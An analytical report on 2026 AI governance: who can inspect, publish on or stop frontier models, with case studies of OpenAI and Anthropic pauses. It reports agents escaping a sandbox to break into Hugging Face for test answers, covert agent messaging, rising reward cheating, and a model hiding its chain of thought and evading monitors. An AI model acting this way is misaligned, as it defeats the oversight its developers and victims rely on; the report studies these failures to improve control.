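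By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. Classified testing gives the center an advantage over private evaluators, who can't easily compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons.

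The government has much less power to act on a bad result. The agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". In June the president also ordered the creation of a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Under either arrangement, if the government learned that a model was dangerous, it would still have to persuade the company to hold it back.

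California legislators have also considered who should be allowed to inspect AI models on the public's behalf. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify them, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Such oversight addresses a weakness in SB 813, because certifiers have a commercial reason to be lenient if developers can choose and pay them and a certificate helps developers in court.

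### The power to publish a judgement

A body without legal authority can still influence a decision by publishing its findings. A public finding that a model's safeguards are weak gives customers a reason to wait and directors a reason to question the chief executive. Publishing works best before the model is released.

Governments don't use this power consistently. The scientific panel's alerts go to the AI Office, and the AI Act protects companies' confidential information. California's Office of Emergency Services will produce yearly reports on critical safety incidents from 2027, but it will anonymise and combine the details, so readers may be unable to tell which company had which incident. The UK institute publishes research and results from some of its tests.

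In November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISSI still helps produce guidance. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment until 22 February on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do. Good guidance may raise the standard of everyone's tests, but customers need findings about a particular model to know whether it is dangerous.

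Private evaluators can be more outspoken, as METR was in its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report, described above. A company has to tolerate this kind of disagreement if it wants the review to convince anyone. But an evaluator that depends on companies for access may hesitate to publish something that could end that access.

### The power to stop a model

The European Commission is the only regulator discussed here that can order a frontier model off the market because of its risks. When it considers it necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that doesn't comply with the request. Before making a request, it may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that would address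 the risk, the Commission can make them binding and leave the model on sale.

The EU's power to have models withdrawn or recalled has two large gaps. It applies to models on the EU market, so it doesn't readily reach a model that exists only on its developer's servers in California, where a training accident would happen. And a company could withdraw a model from Europe while still selling it everywhere else. The procedure is also designed for careful review, with documents, evaluations and dialogue, rather than for stopping a model in an emergency.

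Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials order a company to stop. Both rely on fines for breaking disclosure duties, and the fines are small relative to the companies' size. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO. A $1 million fine is about 0.001% of that. The EU's maximum fine rises with revenue and would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, which is enough to affect a release decision.

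A company may still have good reasons to obey the state laws, since a violation would embarrass it and could help people who sue it later. These pressures encourage the company to report honestly and follow its own published rules. But if it has honestly reported a serious danger and decided to accept it, the state can do nothing more under either law.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

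The most prominent American response to the accidents of 2026 also leaves decisions with companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the one-page accord is voluntary.

The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems with it. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company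 corrects any problems.

On paper, the Accord improves on several of the company arrangements described earlier. An auditor's report would go to directors as well as the chief executive, making it harder for executives to suppress. The Accord also covers training, for which many companies have few rules of their own.

Under the Accord, though, the auditor checks only whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully confirm this about a model that is too dangerous to release. The company would still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and a mild test and still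 comply with the Accord's wording.

The Accord has no legal force. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the Accord, which Trump called "self-policing", with the government review he ordered in June. That review is also voluntary, but it involves officials looking at the model, whereas the Accord does not require companies to show the government anything. The Accord leaves room for later legislation, since its signatories agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

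In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force, whose announced tasks are to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring say the report is due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. The October incident guidance takes the same approach as the Accord. It advises companies to start or resume a training run only if their senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, which leaves the decision to executives even after a model has escaped its controls.

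### Embedded evaluators

Before the Accord, Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company over a long period, whereas outsiders running an ordinary pre-release test get a finished model and a few weeks. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that produce them. Someone present during training could notice, for example, that a team had switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, which tests of the finished model might not reveal.

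Anthropic began with six researchers from METR, who have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Six people can't watch everything in a company where many teams train and test models at once. They will have to sample, so it matters whether METR's researchers or Anthropic chooses the sample.

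Nothing on Amodei's list would give evaluators the power to block a release or a training run. He compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But those supervisors have the state's authority, and a bank that ignores their findings can face orders and penalties. METR's researchers are guests under a voluntary commitment. If they found something alarming and Anthropic's leadership disagreed, their influence would depend on persuading others, such as directors, officials or the public. The right to publish without the company's consent would therefore be more useful to them than further access to its systems.

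One critic, thezvi, calls the commitment excellent but writes that it has not been fully met in practice. He says the companies are doing something useful by letting evaluators in, but neither gives them all the access an employee would have. He thinks the reason is fairly innocent, since even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets, and protecting them while outsiders work in the building is costly and annoying.

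The companies' concern about secrets is fair, because an evaluator who works with several rivals could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. "Employee-like" access is also a loose standard, because a large company restricts what most of its own staff can see. A more useful test is whether evaluators can see whatever they need to check a particular claim. To verify that monitoring covered a whole training run, they need the logs, and perhaps the right to question the person on duty. They may not need the details of how the model was trained. If a company withholds something necessary, the evaluators could at least say publicly which claim they could not check.

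### Amodei's five principles for legislation

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive asked Congress to make much of this compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law built on five principles. The table matches these principles to the four powers, using the fuller accounts in UA.News and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

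| Principle | What the law would require | Power it would create |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks before release, before training and before internal use, and publicly report serious incidents | To be told |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and a regulator can ban a release that is too dangerous | To inspect and to stop |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get employee-level access | To inspect |
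| Speed limits | Companies wait before using a much stronger new model to build its successors | To stop, for a fixed time |
| Pacing | The law can block training or use of a model above a set capability if safeguards have not kept up | To stop, including during training |

The testing would focus on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. For the last principle, Amodei considered two methods. A law could cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or use models above certain thresholds without adequate protection. He prefers the second and would let a regulator set the thresholds. A cap would be easier to check, since computers are easier to count than dangerous skills, but it would also hold back companies with good safeguards.

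In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Amodei's call at that time for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By November he had extended the idea to models that a company trains or uses internally. This is the bigger change in who decides, because a regulator under his plan could intervene months before a model reaches customers, which is roughly when the European power to withdraw it begins.

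*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Under his proposal, companies that followed the law could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care, whereas the original SB 813 offered some legal protection in exchange for certification. A regulator will sometimes approve a model it should have stopped, and the risk of lawsuits would still give the company a reason to be careful.

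thezvi agrees about states and lawsuits but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect as they stand. A company determined to game a risk report could probably do so, and he notes that Anthropic itself writes one framework to satisfy SB 53 and maintains a separate one as its real policy. Someone would have to decide what a report must contain and whether it was good enough. His objection identifies the hard part of the drafting. A legal duty to assess risk mostly produces documents unless an official can reject the assessment and the rejection has a consequence.

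### OpenAI's response of the same day

A few hours later, OpenAI's two leaders, Altman and Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) can exceed people, even if its developers succeed in making it share human aims. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They also propose that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

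This proposal overlaps with Amodei's fifth principle, since both make progress conditional on protection. They differ on who would enforce that condition. Amodei names regulators, licensed testers and a power to ban. OpenAI's leaders write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they leave enforcement open. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" and saying its details will matter a lot. The missing details include who would hold each of the four powers.

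OpenAI is more specific about measurement. It would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model reads a passage of N pieces and gives each correct next piece a probability pᵢ, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is useful because it is a continuous scale, so it can be used to measure progress even after models have reached full marks on an exam.

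Perplexity is a poor basis for a rule that outsiders are supposed to enforce. The result depends on the passage chosen and on how each company's software divides text into pieces. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that Pachocki had called for shared measures of progress in an essay eight days before. If an outside evaluator tested models on a common text, the results could be verified, but perplexity would still miss gains from better reasoning. That weakness matters more for safety, because a model could gain a dangerous capability through such reasoning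 while its perplexity hardly changed.

OpenAI still has a good argument that common standards would protect careful companies from less careful rivals. But this is a reason to enforce the standards, since a standard that rivals may ignore does little for the company that follows it. Amodei also draws this conclusion, saying in InfoCom's account that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

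### Could a regulator be captured, slow or unaccountable?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over its regulator or over the rules themselves. Critics accuse Anthropic of this for nearly opposite reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed in 2025 that the company was using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Anthropic wants weak rules. He calls the November essay very good but says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden certain state laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic harm.

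The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied to the charge of capture by arguing, in UA.News's summary, that real capture happens slowly, over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. This is a reasonable answer to Sacks but a weaker one to Bullock, whose evidence is a draft law that became public through a leak. Semafor reported that one of Anthropic's senior lobbyists later promised to revise the draft, including the part on state laws. To settle the matter, Bullock has suggested that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

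Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that even an honest regulator could do the job. Common Dreams reports their argument that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's dangers, so judging models one at a time is bound to fail and would let companies continue as before with an official stamp of approval. That ignorance is real, but executives share it and are already making these decisions. The argument about the stamp is stronger, because people who would question a company's own assurance might relax if a government gave the same assurance on the same weak evidence. A regulator could reduce this effect by publishing what it tested and how confident it was.

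Slowness is the criticism with the clearest example. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. If CAISI could handle four evaluations at once, each took the full time allowed, and six models arrived in the same week, two would be released without a finished evaluation. The institute concludes that such a requirement is only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allow.

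Reversing the default, so that a model must wait until the agency has finished, would protect the public when the agency is understaffed, but it would also let an understaffed agency delay every company in the industry. A legislature that chose this default would have to pay for enough testers to keep the delays tolerable. Licensed private testers, which Amodei's plan allows, would add capacity faster than government hiring. They would also bring back the problem of companies paying their own inspectors, unless the regulator assigned the testers.

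In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline described concerns about the center's independence, which makes the worry about accountability concrete. While the center can only advise, political interference might soften its reports. If Congress gave it the power to block models, a president could hold back the product of a company that had criticised him, or press for the release of a friend's. Anthropic recognised some of this danger in its June proposal, which warns against overly broad regulatory power in the same passage that asks for the power to block.

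The EU partly protects companies against such abuse by letting them challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts and requiring the Commission to give reasons that judges can examine. But courts are slow, and a model's commercial life may be over before they rule. If a company is wrongly stopped for six months, a later judgment can't restore everything it lost.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. It would take the largest decision, whether to build such AI at all, away from companies and regulators. Someone would still have to test a particular model and decide whether the ban applied.

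## How were the decisions of 2026 taken?

The companies' frameworks describe how decisions should be made. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do about a model that might be able to attack well-defended systems, agents that had already broken into another company, and an order from the US government. Their own statements give dates for much of what they stopped, but far less information about who made the decisions.

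How long a decision took depends on whether one counts from the first sign of danger that anyone in the company saw or from the alert that led someone to act. In the Hugging Face case, the two were almost eight weeks apart.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It wrote that it had reached this conclusion "last night", based on expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days. So the company took a few days to get from results to a conclusion, and less than a day to announce it. Axios reported the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

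The pause that followed did not apply to internal work on Astra that already met the stricter security standards, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so the company was acting as though Astra had been found to reach that level, although it was still unsure. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related jobs were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, which made sense because that research could produce the evidence needed to end the pause.

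By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but its developers thought some of the material might have been in its training data. They therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

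In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident to build a test designed to tempt models into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the finding that it was Critical.

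Two days gave outsiders very little time to object, particularly as OpenAI held back the fuller evidence until launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. Astra also sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors that OpenAI partly relies on to catch a model acting without permission. One safeguard had weakened while others improved, so somebody had to judge that the overall balance was acceptable.

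OpenAI's announcements don't identify who made the decision. Under its framework, the chief executive or a delegate would make it. The announcements also include no recommendation, vote or dissent from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, on the new safety requirements. That they spoke for the policy doesn't establish that they made the decision.

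Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that most of the security specialists who reacted to the August pause welcomed it, but John Strand, who owns a security firm, said that AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves. The rest of the case gives some support to both views. OpenAI stopped work because of a doubt, without waiting for proof, but it then decided by itself when it had done enough and left users with some of the remaining burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

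### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a closed environment with many usual safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to trace the decisions people made.

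| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
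| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken over an internal software service | Took the service offline and repaired it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 23 to 25 July | The investigation continued | Shut down the family of models, then all training and use of the main model involved |

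The advice of 27 June was probably the best missed chance. The alarm worked and reached the right people, who correctly worked out that a test was causing the activity but still let it run. The alert may have looked less serious than it was because a model that is supposed to be hacking will set off hacking alarms. The failure was in what people concluded from the alert, so better detection would not have fixed it.

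On 5 July the decision-makers knew they were dealing with a damaged service, but they did not know that agents had been using it to communicate. They fixed the flaw they had found, and the tests started again two days later. Agents were back on the internet within the first minutes of 8 July. The decision to restart was therefore as important as any decision to stop that month, and the people making it had less information than the company as a whole. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

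Staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During those hours the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own research systems. The delay was 22 days counting from the alert of 27 June, and 54 days counting from the forbidden internet access of 26 May. The speed of the response on 19 July made no difference to Hugging Face, because the agents had already broken in between 11 and 13 July. After the main shutdown, OpenAI found one more version of the model running and switched it off on 29 July.

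On-call staff gave the June advice and incident responders began the July stop. OpenAI says teams reported regularly to executive leadership, but it doesn't say who ordered the wider shutdown. In its report, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing activity, isolating systems and approving a restart, which suggests these rights were not clear enough in July. The SAG and the board's safety committee are part of the governance process that later reviewed the investigation and repairs. The report contains no vote or opinion from either.

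### Had the July models already crossed the line?

While OpenAI was still investigating, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might already have passed the company's red lines. The Critical threshold covers new kinds of attack that a model devises when given only a broad goal. If a model reached it, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

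The experts had a fair case. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI accepts in its technical report that they successfully attacked "hardened production environments". Yet in September the company called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical. OpenAI could answer that the incident did not prove that any single model met the definition, because many agents had pooled their work and had been helped by passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet. But an attacker could also run many copies of a model and look for exposed keys, so a reviewer who considers only one copy at a time could underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

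If the July incident was enough to call the model Critical, OpenAI's duty to halt development arose in July. OpenAI did stop the model involved on 25 July, but as part of its response to an incident and without announcing that the threshold had applied.

### The training hold that followed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research systems for any job in which they could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then considered each job separately. The two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model that cheats successfully therefore learns to cheat more. OpenAI found that forms of cheating had become more common during training runs that contributed to the July incident.

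This pause is hard to attribute to a single event. OpenAI's statement of 18 August cites both the intrusion and the early evidence about Astra. Axios reports that the company presented its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach. The two cases overlapped in time and shared many repairs, although Astra was not one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

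OpenAI kept the largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold until 28 August. It restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, while continuing to hold back some smaller experimental runs. The hold had a stated condition for ending it, which is better than a pause of arbitrary length, but OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had met it. The restart came four days before OpenAI told the public that Astra was Critical.

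### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI later tested its new monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning and actions as they work, against records of the July incident. OpenAI says that if the system had been running at the time, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is encouraging, but the test was not blind. While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had been used to improve it. A more demanding test would use incidents the developers had not studied. It would also count false alarms, because staff who receive too many soon stop taking them seriously.

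Paging the security team also does not stop a test. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, but the test continued. The more important change may be August's 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts, which makes a pause the default. Staff would need a good reason to continue a test, rather than a reason to stop it as in June. Even so, the rule depends on what counts as a false alarm, since a tired engineer could dismiss an alert because "it's only the hacking test".

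Coverage is another weak point. OpenAI already had similar monitors before July but had not applied them to these tests. It now requires them for every training run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. They add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work they monitor, so there will always be a reason to ask for exceptions. The monitors also depend on a model's written reasoning reflecting its real motives. Fortune (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that it doesn't always do so, and Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this risk.

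### The network escape of 20 September

OpenAI had to use its new procedures within weeks, when a model in training reached the live internet on 20 September. According to Business Today, an alert came within 15 minutes and human review followed three minutes later.

The fair comparison with July is the time from escape to alert, which fell from eleven days to fifteen minutes, a large improvement. In July, agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to a stop came on 19 July. The three minutes are not comparable with July's 5 hours and 34 minutes, because they measure only how soon someone looked, while the July figure runs until staff began stopping the tests. If the 30-minute limit started with the alert, staff following the rule would have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the escape.

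Whether 45 minutes is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. In the decisive step of the July intrusion, the agents placed a specially prepared file on Hugging Face and received confidential information back within three minutes. In another case that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July while testing OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That is quick for people, but an agent can do a lot in an hour, so OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut a model down automatically.

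The escape also shows that one event can require decisions at two levels. Ending a single run is a job for whoever is on duty. OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, which affected much of its research and presumably needed senior approval. OpenAI's rules for alerts cover the first decision but set no time limit, quorum or voting rule for the second.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

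OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had yet to meet the company's safety standards, before the public had access, so there was nothing to recall and no attack to contain. The pressure was commercial, since every week of delay gave competitors an opportunity. Of the cases here, this is the closest to an ordinary release review. It is also the one in which a vote or a written dissent would reveal the most about how OpenAI weighs safety against revenue, but OpenAI has published neither.

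A company that holds back a model's release may still let employees use the model, or use it to train other models. "Held back" can therefore describe anything from locked-away weights to daily internal use. OpenAI later divided a model's life into three stages, which lets it specify more precisely which uses a hold covers.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

In June, Anthropic withdrew its newest model from the market three days after its public launch. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported that the company was complying with a US national security order. Anthropic had not itself decided that the model was too dangerous.

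On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Newsday names the department, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the order. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the letter to Amodei. The Standing is a little-known site, so this detail is less certain than the department's role. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick did later confirm publicly that the restrictions had been relaxed.

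The US government ordered the suspension because of a suspected way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to iClarified's *US Government Forces Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic announced the suspension the same day. It is unclear how long officials had known about the suspected weakness before they acted.

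The government's order required cutting off access only for foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic chose to comply by switching both models off for every customer.

Anthropic's other models stayed available. On 26 June the government let a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to American Companies, a little-known business site. The site also reports that a new safety filter blocked the suspect technique in over 99% of tested attempts. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the suspension, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

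In this case American officials did more than advise. In June the government used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to much the same effect as a power to withdraw a model. It acted faster than the European procedure is likely to, but its order was blunt and came with little explanation, which makes it hard for anyone to check. Outsiders can't tell from the published facts whether the order prevented serious harm or was a needless hold that affected customers around the world.

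### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced several kinds of restraint in one essay, and press reports have conflated them. They include a later start to pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data), a hold on releasing finished models, and a limit on what Anthropic's own employees may do with an existing model.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six-week delay applied to a model's public release, but neither of the Amodei passages he quotes gives a number of weeks. In one, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the launch of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. In the other, about internal use, he wrote that the company had delayed full deployment of a model while it continued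 testing and strengthened its monitoring. The headline of Lotz's earlier article on the same essay refers to a "training delay", so the six weeks were probably a delay to pretraining.

Each delay reduces a different risk. Postponing pretraining keeps a more capable model from existing yet, so nobody can steal it and it cannot escape. Delaying release protects the public from misuse, but employees may still be running the model. Limiting internal use addresses the kind of accident OpenAI had in July. Describing all this as a six-week release delay would understate what Anthropic did about accidents, and could suggest a mid-January launch that nobody has promised.

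Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The company will therefore make a fresh judgement then, but there is no published test that the safeguards must pass. Johnson also reads the pause as an attempt to nudge other companies towards a larger halt. If so, it may end for reasons unrelated to fixing a filter, for example because rivals have ignored it.

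The word "recently" also does not show when the release pause began. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, so the pause either began after that, ended before it, or covered other models. Johnson names only Amodei as a decision-maker and mentions no vote by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### When did outsiders find out?

A company may act and disclose at different speeds. In the Astra case, OpenAI informed the public less than a day after reaching its conclusion. In the Hugging Face case, it told the victim on 20 July, the day it found the connection, and the public a day later.

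The Hugging Face disclosure looks much slower when measured from the break-in, which began on 11 July. Hugging Face discovered it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told the company where the attack had come from. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would not have shortened this period much, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

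The public waited even longer for an account of the warnings. The technical report on the 27 June alert came out on 26 August, 60 days after the alert and about three months after staff first saw the forbidden internet access. Some of that time went into a real investigation, but a short notice in July that the company had seen and dismissed an earlier alarm would have helped other laboratories re-examine their own alarms.

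OpenAI was quicker when it had an established routine to follow. On 5 July its staff found that someone had compromised the internal software service, and on 6 July they reported the underlying flaw to the company that makes the software. Computer security has long had customs for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them, but AI companies have no equally settled way to report that a model has misbehaved.

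### The cases compared

The table separates Anthropic's two holds, since different people imposed them for different reasons.

| Case | Trigger | Who is known to have decided | Evidence to action | What stopped | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Cyber tests and expert assessments | OpenAI; no individual named | A few days | Internal work below the new security standard; release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient; release on 3 September |
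| Hugging Face | Security alert of 19 July, after earlier warnings | Incident responders for the first stop; nobody named for the wider one | 5 h 34 min from that alert; 22 days from the June alert | The tests, then the model involved, then some training of other models | New security and safety requirements; largest run restarted on 28 August |
| September escape | Model in training reached the internet | No individual named | 15 min to detection, 3 more to human review | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Unclear |
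| GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not yet meet safety standards | OpenAI; no individual named | Not published | Release | Stated condition: meeting those standards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Suspected way around safeguards | Commerce Department; Anthropic chose to cut off all customers | Same day, from order to suspension | All customer access | Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June |
| November delay | Safeguards not yet good enough | Anthropic, as announced by Amodei | Not published | Probably pretraining; separately, some releases and some internal use | Review of progress due by January |

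None of the published accounts of these cases includes a vote, a quorum or a recorded dissent. The statements would read much the same whether everyone agreed, people argued fiercely, or one executive decided alone. Outsiders can't tell which decisions a group made, so they can't use these cases to judge whether group review improves such decisions.

In 2026, the companies could begin to stop a single activity within hours, and by September they could detect an escape within minutes. The longest delay arose because people who had a warning did not treat it as a reason to stop, and because one team had information that it did not pass to the team making the decision. A faster meeting of senior executives on 19 July would have changed little, but a rule that sent the June alert to someone with a duty to stop the test might have prevented the break-in.

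In every case whose outcome is known, the party that imposed the hold also decided when to lift it. OpenAI restarted its own training, and the Commerce Department withdrew its own order. Someone who has just spent weeks strengthening safeguards is unlikely to be the most sceptical judge of whether they work, and an official who has made a disputed order may be slow to admit that it was unnecessary.

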